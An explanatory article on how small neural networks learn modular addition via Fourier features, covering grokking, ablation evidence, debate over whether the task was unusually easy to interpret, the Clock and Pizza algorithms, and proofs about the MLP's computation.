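# Was modular addition an unusually easy target for mechanistic interpretability?

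## What did researchers find inside a network trained on modular addition?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its weights and activations carry out. The weights are adjustable numbers that an automatic training procedure changes little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a given input. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight, but for most networks, researchers know far more about the outputs than about how the network computes them.

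Mechanistic interpretability's standard example of success is a very small network that does modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, for example, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In 2022 and 2023 researchers worked out how a network adds modulo 113 and wrote its procedure in a few lines of trigonometry. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) calls modular addition "a standard testbed for toy interpretability research", and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered. Researchers disagree about how much this result reveals about other networks, since few tasks are as tidy.

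### The task and the network

Modular addition is an algorithmic task, meaning that the correct answer follows from a short exact rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) did much to interest researchers in using such tasks to study neural networks. In *Grokking*, they trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to complete the tables of various two-number operations. The network sees some entries of the table during training and has to fill in the rest. Each number is presented as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5, or that the symbols are numbers at all. The network has to learn anything it represents about their order from the table entries.

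Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set p to 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. Their transformer has a single layer and reads three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding table turns each symbol into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then carry information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the two numbers. The next part, the MLP, has 512 units, or neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. A final set of weights converts the neurons' values into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

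The network has roughly 227,000 weights, more than enough to memorise a few thousand answers. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero.

### Grokking

At first the network memorised the training pairs. Its accuracy on them quickly reached 100%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low and climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. Power and colleagues had named this pattern grokking, meaning a network's sudden success on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In their most striking case, division modulo 97, the network was almost perfect on the training half of the table within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half.

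Grokking occurs only under certain training conditions. At p = 113, Nanda and colleagues observed it when they trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 10 or 20%, the network did not master the unseen pairs within 40,000 epochs, and with 60% or more it mastered them without delay. The network never grokked without weight decay or some substitute for it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data.

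Grokking made people want to look inside these networks, but the algorithm they found does not depend on it. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks on 60% or more of the pairs, and these learned the same algorithm without a delay in generalizing.

### The algorithm, step by step

The network's method is a version of adding on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, with positions written as sines and cosines. To add a and b on the dial, one turns the pointer by a marks and then by b marks. If the total reaches 113, the pointer has gone once round and rests on the remainder, so the "modulo" part needs no separate operation.

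The network uses several dials. On a dial of frequency k, each step from one number to the next moves the pointer k marks instead of one, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. When a network internally represents the sine or cosine of a number at one of these frequencies, that representation is called a Fourier feature. For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same waves up to sign. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies.

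The network first turns a and b into cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb at each key frequency. This takes almost no computation because every number has its own row in the embedding table. Training only has to store the right 113 values there, and the network looks them up without calculating any sines.

The second step combines the two numbers by the angle-addition identities of school trigonometry:

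cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

These formulas require products, but a layer of weights can only add up multiples of its inputs, so the products have to come from the network's non-linear parts. An attention head multiplies the share of attention it gives to a symbol by the information it carries over from that symbol. Two of the four heads produce products this way, each at a single frequency, while the other two mainly amplify the key-frequency signals. The MLP's neurons produce further products. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), the write-up that preceded the paper, describes the details of this multiplication as highly convoluted.

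In the third step the network scores every candidate answer c by a further identity:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants that the output weights can hold, so the score is a weighted sum of two quantities the network already has. It reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the remainder of a + b. The logit for c is the sum of these scores over the key frequencies, with some frequencies weighted more than others.

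A small case shows the whole procedure. Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With k = 1, w is a seventh of a full turn, about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes the cosine and sine pair (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities then give

cos w(a+b) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin w(a+b) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is precisely where the number 2 sits on the dial. The remaining step compares this position with that of every candidate. The table lists the scores with k = 1, with k = 2, and with the two added together.

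| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 2, already scores highest, at 1 against 0.62 for its neighbours 1 and 3. The second frequency places those neighbours far from 2 on its dial, which widens the gap: the summed score is 2 for the right answer and 0.40 for each neighbour. Adding the third and last frequency available for p = 7 would give 3 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

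When p = 113, neighbouring marks on the dial are so close that with a single frequency the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the right one. Changing k changes which wrong answer comes second but does not widen the gap. At k = 14 the runner-up is 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one mark short of a full turn. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. If all five key frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its closest rival, 16 away, would score 2.59. The network could in principle use one frequency and magnify the gap, but that takes large weights, which weight decay penalises. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason several frequencies also appear in its modular addition network.

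### The evidence that the network works this way

All correct methods of modular addition give the same answers, so getting the right answers from a formula doesn't prove that a network uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for the formula's parts inside the network and then interfered with them.

The network has a clear periodic structure. When the researchers decomposed the embedding table into waves, only six of the 56 frequencies had any appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network make significant use of just five. A table of arbitrary values would have spread its strength over all 56. The share of attention that each head gives to a, as opposed to b, also rises and falls as a wave at one key frequency, and a simple formula of this form accounts for about 98 to 99% of the variation. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns,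 a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

For 433 of the 512 neurons in between (84.6%), a short formula in the sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. Nanda and colleagues also fitted the logits as a weighted sum of the five terms cos w(a+b−c). This fit has only five coefficients, but it explains 95% of the variance across more than 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and candidate answer c.

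These correlations, however close, are weaker evidence than ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation to see what depends on it. Researchers measure the effect using the loss, the penalty that training reduces. The loss approaches zero as the probability the network assigns to the right answers approaches 1, while guessing uniformly at random among 113 candidates gives a loss of 4.73.

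| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key-frequency cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b) terms in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Let only the ten sine and cosine patterns reach the logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Block those ten patterns and let everything else through | 5.27 |

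Removing any one key frequency raised the loss markedly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. The improvements in the table are stronger evidence for the trigonometric account than the damage is. If the account had missed something the network needs, reducing the network to what the account describes should have made it perform worse, but in three of four cases it performed better. The removed parts seem to be mostly noise, probably including remnants of the memorised answers.

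The account also explained grokking by showing that the sudden improvement on unseen pairs followed a gradual change inside the network. Nanda and colleagues tested copies of the network saved during training, measuring how well each did with only the key frequencies and how much worse it did on the training pairs without them. Up to epoch 1,400 the network only memorised, and the key frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network relied more and more on the trigonometric method for the training pairs, although its accuracy on unseen pairs did not improve. That accuracy jumped afterwards, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

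Four more training runs from different random starting points produced the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies, though the frequencies differed between runs. Removing them raised the loss of those four networks to between 6.5 and 11. Two-layer transformers, and networks for p = 53 and p = 109, gave similar results. The cosine formula fit least well for networks trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, instead of weight decay. Their embeddings were not sparse in frequency, and at the mildest dropout setting the formula explained only 71 to 74% of the variance in the logits.

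Even in the main network, the description does not fit 79 of the neurons well, and the formula leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. Later work also revised parts of the explanation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that other training settings produced different circuits for the same task. Still, the explanation was exceptionally complete for a trained network, and it had passed tests it could have failed.

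### Two claims about what the result means

On the optimistic reading, the work shows that neural networks learn algorithms that people can recover. In the abstract of the conference version, Nanda and colleagues write without qualification that it is "possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks". The inputs were bare symbols, and training rewarded only correct answers and small weights, not legibility. The network still learned an exact method, which Nanda stresses he had not thought of until he read it off the weights. Other researchers have since found the same structure in quite different networks. Pearce and colleagues found it in one with 24 neurons that adds modulo 67, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that receives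 its numbers as pictures. On this reading, if ordinary training produces a readable algorithm without rewarding readability, the tangled look of a larger network's weights is not evidence that the network is unreadable. Researchers may only need better tools and more patience.

A sceptic could accept every measurement and still attribute the success to the task, which by luck or design had a solution that was bound to be recoverable. Its symmetry makes sines and cosines the natural terms for a solution, its inputs are few enough to check one by one, and the network is trained on nothing else. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) also observes of this study and its successors on related operations that "the solution itself was well-known", so the work on the network supplied evidence for an existing algorithm. The identities are old, but Nanda was surprised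 to find a network using them. There were also visible clues. Power and colleagues had already plotted the output weights of a modular addition network and seen the numbers arranged in a circle. In 2022, *Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, reported a similar structure emerging in the embeddings just as the network began to succeed on unseen pairs.

With a slightly different task, there could have been no algorithm to find. When Power and colleagues replaced a + b with a³ + ab² + b, modulo 97, their network never got beyond memorising, even with 95% of the table to learn from. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that the field's narrow scope invites "cherry-picked" achievements, and Nanda later called this problem "unusually easy" and his choice of it semi-accidental. On this view, the experiment with a network that adds modulo 113 established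 that people can recover an algorithm when a short one exists, the mathematics is already familiar to them, and the network does only one thing. It doesn't show whether a language model meets any of those conditions.

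## Which properties of the task made it easy?

Modular addition was mainly easy for researchers to analyse, rather than easy for networks to learn. Networks that see only 30% of the input pairs take thousands of epochs to master it, and they often fail outright when the sum has many terms. But once a network had learned the task, almost everything about the task helped Nanda and colleagues work out how the network performed it. Critics tend to mention these advantages together, although some helped far more than others.

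### Few inputs and an exact answer

There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, so Nanda and colleagues could run the network on every possible input. One of their main tools, splitting the logits into waves over a and b, requires a value for each pair. Using the complete grid, they found that only twenty of the 12,769 possible wave components had significant strength. Covering every input also removed the risk that an explanation would hold on a sample but fail on other inputs.

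A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, and running a model on all of them at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Researchers therefore have to choose a sample of inputs, and their choice affects what they find.

Some steps did not need the full grid, though. The embedding table has one row per number, so its waves are visible in 113 rows of weights without running the network on any pairs. A small grid of pairs also has a drawback, because a network can memorise it. When Nanda and colleagues moved to p = 401, where 30% of the pairs is about 48,000 examples, their networks learned the general method immediately and they could not get grokking.

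Every pair also has exactly one right answer, which anyone can compute, so the researchers knew their explanation had to end with logits that peak at the remainder of a + b. They could propose a formula with that property, cos w(a+b−c), and measure how much of the logits it accounted for. They could also tell the parts of the network that add from the parts that store training answers, because only the parts that add help on unseen pairs. Most text has several acceptable continuations, so a researcher studying a language model first has to decide which behaviour to explain and what counts as getting it right.

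### A small network with a single job

The attention heads were unusually simple because the model had only one layer. The equals sign is the same in every example, and nothing has mixed a with b before the heads read them. How a head divides its attention between a and b therefore depends on two entries, one for each number, in a single list of 113 values. In each head, that list is close to a single wave. Heads in a second layer would read positions that may already contain information about both numbers, so a list of 113 values could no longer describe how they divide their attention.

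However, adding a second layer did not change the algorithm. In five two-layer transformers, the cosine formula explained 84 to 92% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network. Some of these networks had learned the task less well, so the looser fit may have little to do with the extra layer.

It probably mattered more that the network only does addition. Nanda and colleagues describe their task as "solved with a single circuit", a circuit being a part of a network that carries out one job, whereas larger models have many. With only one task, any regularity in the neurons relates to addition or to memorised answers. If the network also translated French, the same neurons could take part in both tasks, and removing a wave could damage abilities that nobody was measuring.

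Weight decay then removed much of what the network had memorised. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show how much the result depends on its strength. They trained networks without attention on 80% of the pairs, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones. With no weight decay, the network fitted all the training answers, including the random ones, but scored 0% on unseen pairs. At 0.0001, it scored nearly 100% on both the training answers and the unseen pairs, so it had learned to add and had also memorised the random answers. At 0.0005, it still generalised well but no longer reproduced the random answers, and at 0.001 training failed to converge. Weight decay shrank most neurons almost to nothing, and the few that grew were each concentrated on one frequency.

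The Fourier features do not come from this long clean-up or depend on grokking. The Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* reports that small networks trained on every pair modulo 71 learned them anyway, although training still penalised large weights.

### Why the group matters most

The formula fits on one line because of the task's algebra, not because of these conveniences. Under modular addition, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 form a group: adding any two of them gives a number in the same set, addition is associative, adding zero changes nothing, and subtraction undoes any addition. The group is also commutative, since a + b = b + a.

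The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the number's own place and 0 everywhere else. Let x be the list for a, and y the list for b. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) writes entry c of the correct output as

(x ∗ y)_c = Σ_s x_s · y_(c−s)

where s runs over all p places and the subscripts wrap round modulo p. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. With one-hot lists, the only product that is not zero is the one with s = a and c − s = b, so the result is a list with a single 1, in place a + b. In the earlier example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the product appears at c = 2, because 2 − 5 is −3, which is 4 modulo 7.

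In this form, every entry of the output depends on every entry of both inputs. The discrete Fourier transform removes that tangle. It rewrites a list as a set of waves, with one complex number for each frequency k:

X_k = Σ_j x_j · e^(−iwj), where w = 2πk/p

For a one-hot list the sum has a single term, e^(−iwa), which equals cos wa − i sin wa. This is just the position of a on the dial of frequency k, seen in a mirror. The transform turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, one frequency at a time, so the output at frequency k is

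e^(−iwa) · e^(−iwb) = e^(−iw(a+b))

Multiplying out the sines and cosines gives back the two angle-addition identities that the network uses. What happens at frequency 14 has no effect on frequency 35. Transforming back then gives a score for each candidate answer c:

score(c) = (1/p) · [1 + 2 Σ_k cos w(a+b−c)]

with k running over the (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. The score is exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. The earlier sums for p = 7, which were 3 and −0.5, give (1 + 6)/7 = 1 and (1 − 1)/7 = 0. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, state the algorithm in this complete form. A trained network can make do with five of the 56 cosines because it only needs the right answer to score highest.

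The same algebra explains why a table of 113³ (1,442,897) logits can be described by so few numbers. Adding the same amount to a and c doesn't change whether c is the correct answer, and the same holds for b and c. If a network's logits have this symmetry, they can depend only on a + b − c, which has 113 possible values. The group structure therefore reduces the table to 113 numbers, a far larger reduction than training then makes by settling on five frequencies, which leaves five coefficients. The trained network's symmetry is close but not exact. At frequency 14, the two products in the cosine identity have weights of 44.6 and 43.6, which would be equal if the symmetry were perfect.

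Any group, commutative or not, would allow the cut from n³ numbers to n. The remaining pieces are simple waves because modular addition is commutative. Adding a fixed number to every entry shifts the whole list along, and a matrix can represent each shift. The order of two shifts makes no difference, so matrices of this kind all share one set of basic patterns, which a shift only multiplies by a number. Those patterns are the Fourier waves. When order does matter, no such shared set exists, and the analyst has to work with small matrices instead of single numbers.

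Wang and colleagues found these shift matrices in the statistics of the training table, without assuming that waves were relevant. If the weights start small and the table is complete, the equations for a neuron's growth separate, approximately, into one set for each frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that follows as a competition between frequencies inside every neuron. The frequency that wins is the one that happens to start strongest and with its waves best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. In the paper's network for p = 23, each of the 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency. This helps explain why researchers could interpret individual neurons, which need not be possible when features interfere with one another during training.

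The symmetry would have helped less if nobody had known how to look for it. Fourier analysis was a standard tool long before neural networks, and Nanda and colleagues could apply it directly. The same structure is easy to miss in modular multiplication. When Mallinar and colleagues trained learners to multiply modulo 61, the matrices describing the learned features had no obvious pattern until the researchers reordered the rows and columns. Every non-zero number modulo 61 is a power of 2. For example, 3 is 2⁶, 4 is 2², and their product, 12, is 2⁸. Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, called discrete logarithms, modulo 60. When the rows and columns are sorted by these exponents, the matrices show the same stripes as for addition. Someone who did not know about discrete logarithms might have concluded that the learned features were messy.

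### Does the algorithm belong to the task or to neural networks?

If modular addition leads many kinds of learner to Fourier features, then finding them in a transformer reveals more about addition than about transformers. Mallinar and colleagues tested this with a learner that is not a neural network. They started from a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Their version, a Recursive Feature Machine, keeps revising what counts as similar:

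1. It fits the training pairs exactly, by solving a set of linear equations.
2. It measures how strongly the predictions respond to each part of the input, averages this over the training pairs and records the result in a matrix.
3. It reweights the inputs with that matrix, so that influential directions count for more, and starts again.

The machine has no neurons, and it isn't trained by adjusting weights to lower a loss. Modulo 61, it made no errors on its training pairs from the first round on, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The matrix changed gradually throughout, developing stripes in the blocks that relate a to b, with the same value along each diagonal. Such a block is essentially a weighted sum of shifts, so the Fourier transform splits it into separate frequencies too. Small neural networks trained on the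 same task developed the same stripes.

The stripes are nearly all that a model needs to learn modular addition. Mallinar and colleagues filled a striped matrix with random values and used it to transform the inputs. An ordinary kernel machine then learned to add better than the Recursive Feature Machine had. A neural network trained on 17.5% of the pairs reached 100% accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on the original inputs. The researchers also proved that a kernel machine with suitable striped matrices computes exactly the Fourier algorithm. Their proof assumes training on the whole table and a separate matrix for each possible answer, so it does not quite cover the machine they trained.

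*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that some kernel machines cannot do well on modular addition unless they train on some constant fraction of all possible examples, however large p is. These machines fix their measure of similarity before seeing any data and treat all symbols alike. For them, the addition table is no easier than a version with the symbols scrambled, and they would have to do well on every scrambled version at once. A neural network behaves much like such a machine early in training, which fits the observation that it memorises first. Later it builds its own features, and the paper proves that networks with suitably small weights can do well with a share of the examples that shrinks as p grows. The limit on kernel machines does not apply to the Recursive Feature Machine, because it learns its measure of similarity from the data.

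Morwani et al. derived the same features theoretically in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). The margin is the smallest gap, across all inputs, between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. They assume that training maximizes the margin for weights of a given size, and work out which features simplified networks must then learn for modular addition and for finite groups in general. He et al. point out that the theory relies on a non-standard penalty for large weights, so it does not describe ordinary training exactly.

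The Fourier features therefore seem to come from the task, provided the learner can build features from the data. This weakens the case for optimism about interpreting networks in general. Researchers could interpret this network partly because addition has one natural set of features that quite different learners converge on, and there is no similar guarantee for a task without such a set. When a task has known structure, though, the convergence is useful because an analyst can work out what to look for before examining the network.

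### The same symmetry with harder inputs

A task can keep the symmetry and still be complicated in other ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* replaces the symbols with handwritten letters. Its network is a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The letters A to W stand for the numbers modulo 23, and the network has to draw the letter for the sum. When each number always came with the same picture, the trigonometric identities explained 87 to 96% of the variance in the relevant internal signals, at four frequencies, but a picture that never varies is little different from a symbol.

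With 256 different pictures for each letter, the standard one-layer network did not learn to add, even when widened. It succeeded once the researchers put an extra MLP before the attention heads. That MLP grouped the varied handwriting into roughly one cluster per letter, and accuracy on unseen pairs reached 94%. The network did the arithmetic in the early steps and drew the answer in the later ones. When the researchers inserted a partly blurred picture of a wrong answer, the network could correct it at early steps but never from step 20 of 50 onwards, around the point where the periodic structure in its neurons broke down.

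The study gives a formula for the arithmetic, but for recognising a handwritten G it reports only that clusters form. Changing the output also made the network harder to study, because there were no logits to read. The researchers needed a second network, a letter classifier, to decide which number the first one had drawn.

The algebra is just as simple with more terms. At each frequency, the transform of a sum of eight numbers is a product of eight factors, rather than the two factors for a sum of two numbers. But Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, explain that without some easier examples, networks cannot reduce even their training loss on such sums with a practical amount of computing. Changing any one number changes the answer, and knowing all but one gives no information about the answer, so the network has no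 partial solution to build on.

To remedy this, they sometimes ask the network for the remainder modulo a number several times larger, which the running total exceeds less often. The table gives the resulting accuracy after training on a million examples. In the last column, the network receives each number as a point on a circle and answers in the same form.

| Terms | Modulus | Accuracy with numbers as symbols | Accuracy with numbers as points on a circle |
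|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 97 | 81.9% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 257 | 21.7% | 99.4% |
| 32 | 97 | 62.2% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 257 | 12.6% | 88.5% |

A point on a circle is a Fourier feature, so the networks in the last column start with features that the others have to learn. They also train on a different loss, which may explain part of the difference. Networks can therefore learn many-term addition, though it is hard, and much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the features.

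Adding more numbers may also require a larger network. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) shows that 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons are enough for a network that adds k numbers modulo p with the largest possible margin. That is 448 neurons for two numbers modulo 113 and about 1.8 million for eight, although a smaller network might also manage. Because Nanda and colleagues used only two terms, a small network could solve the task, and the task's symmetry made the solution readable.

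### Which advantages survive in other tasks

Later studies gave up different combinations of these advantages. Some trained small networks on non-commutative groups, such as the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Others trained small networks on simple tasks with no group structure, and others studied language models. Even weight decay plays a different role in language models. Developers commonly use it, but they do not make tens of thousands of passes over one small table, and much of what a language model memorises, such as names and dates, is worth keeping.

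| Advantage of modular addition | Non-commutative groups | Small tasks without a group structure | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can run every input | Kept (14,400 pairs for five objects) | Usually kept | Lost |
| Each input has one exact answer | Kept | Kept | Kept only for some prompts, such as sums |
| The rule is a group | Kept | Lost | Lost, except in cases such as counting months |
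| Order makes no difference | Lost | Varies, but gives no waves without a group | Lost, with the same exceptions |
| Mathematicians already knew the natural features | Kept | Usually lost | Mostly lost |
| The network has one layer | Usually kept | Often kept | Lost |
| The network does nothing else | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Long training with weight decay removes memorised answers | Kept | Kept if the researchers choose | Mostly lost |

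## Was modular addition itself fully explained?

Modular addition was only partly explained. Nanda and colleagues identified the Fourier features, the key frequencies and the main term in the logits, and later studies of similar transformers have retained all three. They did not explain how the MLP turns sines and cosines of a and b into products, but other researchers have since explained much of this step. Researchers have also found what looked like a second algorithm, then disputed whether it is one.

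### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, like Nanda and colleagues' network. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every head always gave a and b equal weight. Both kinds learned to add correctly and placed the numbers on circles at a few frequencies, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms. They called the standard transformer's algorithm Clock and the other one Pizza.

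A head with fixed attention cannot multiply information about a by a share that depends on b. It can only average the two. On a dial of frequency k, with w = 2πk/p as before, the average of the two positions is the midpoint between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint's direction from the centre of the dial depends only on a + b, but its angle is half the required one, so the MLP has to double it. When the factor in front is negative, the midpoint lands on the opposite side of the centre. This doesn't change the result, because doubling the angle turns the extra half turn into a full one. All the midpoints for a given answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the region around each line is a pair of opposite pizza slices.

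In the earlier case of 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1, the two positions are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). Their midpoint is (−0.56, −0.70), at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The doubling doesn't require multiplying a by b, because the cosine of a doubled angle 2t is roughly |cos t| − |sin t|, and neurons that replace negative values with zero can easily produce absolute values.

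At each key frequency, the two algorithms give these logits:

Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

Clock and Pizza scores both peak at the right answer, but the extra factor in Pizza shrinks all the scores when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the dial. For 5 + 2 modulo 7, with k = 1, the factor is 0.22, so the right answer scores only 0.08 above the next-highest answers, compared with 0.38 under Clock. At k = 2 the factor for the same pair is 0.90. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs with a small factor at one frequency have a larger factor at another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

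Their main test to tell the algorithms apart uses the fact that only the Pizza logits depend on a − b. They took the logit of the right answer for every pair and grouped the pairs by a − b. They then divided the average spread within a group by the overall spread, and called the ratio distance irrelevance. It is close to 0 if a − b largely determines the logit and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. A second test compares how a logit responds to small changes in the representations of a and of b. Pizza averages the two representations, so the responses should match, while under Clock they generally differ. Their similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

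With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, while the Clock formula explained 75%. When Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and learned attention in varying proportions, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the learned share grew, and wider networks switched at a higher learned share.

Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the paper's strict standard for circles, and the share was between 6 and 12% for those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these networks.

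### How the MLP multiplies

Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs. Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle, but only by running it on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) called the MLP's computation the "final black box" in these models and set out to explain it. Lawrence Chan worked on both this paper and the original study by Nanda and colleagues.

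They judged their explanation by a stricter standard than a good fit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had proposed turning an explanation of a network into a compact proof, which establishes a lower bound on the network's accuracy with less computation than testing every input. The proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are.

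Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound on its accuracy, but this takes the most work and requires no understanding. Guaranteeing an accuracy of at least zero takes no work at all. A good explanation allows a short proof with a useful bound. The proof must assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, so gaps in understanding weaken the guarantee. Gross and colleagues studied small networks that find the largest of several numbers. They found that shorter proofs needed more understanding, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

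Yip and colleagues applied this idea to the MLP of a fixed-attention network that adds modulo 59. Almost every one of the MLP's 512 neurons works mainly at a single frequency. Ignoring a factor that depends on a − b, each neuron's input is cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), where the phase φ is specific to that neuron. The neuron applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and then adds to the logit of each candidate answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the phases of the neurons at each frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

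Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a+b−c)

with φ running once round the circle. The right-hand side is the term that the network needs. No neuron multiplies a by b, but the clipped waves add up to the product.

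To bound the error, Yip and colleagues used the fact that the slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2. This limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area, whatever a, b and c are, so one pass over the neurons covers every input. The time required grows only linearly with the number of parameters. The bounds on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70 at the four key frequencies, where a bound of 1 would be worthless. The actual errors, found by checking every input, were between 0.03 and 0.05. The proof confirms that the explanation captures some of what the network does, but the bounds are more than ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this gap to an incomplete understanding of the integration. The proof also bounds only the error of one step, not the accuracy of the whole network.

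The explanation did not fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, the input and output sides of each relevant neuron had the same main frequency, and 78 of those 100 also clearly showed the doubled phases at all key frequencies.

They also found an anomaly in the Pizza account. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits of their supposed Pizza network, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%. The cause was a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to −cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c), which supports the right answer where the Pizza factor is close to zero. For example, the Pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1, but subtracting 0.42 · cos w(a−b) from it keeps the result between about 0.42 and 0.72. Zhong and colleagues had also seen the doubled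 frequencies, but judged them unimportant to the network's predictions. Their comparison of the formulas could not reveal the effect because it isolated one circle, which removes the second wave.

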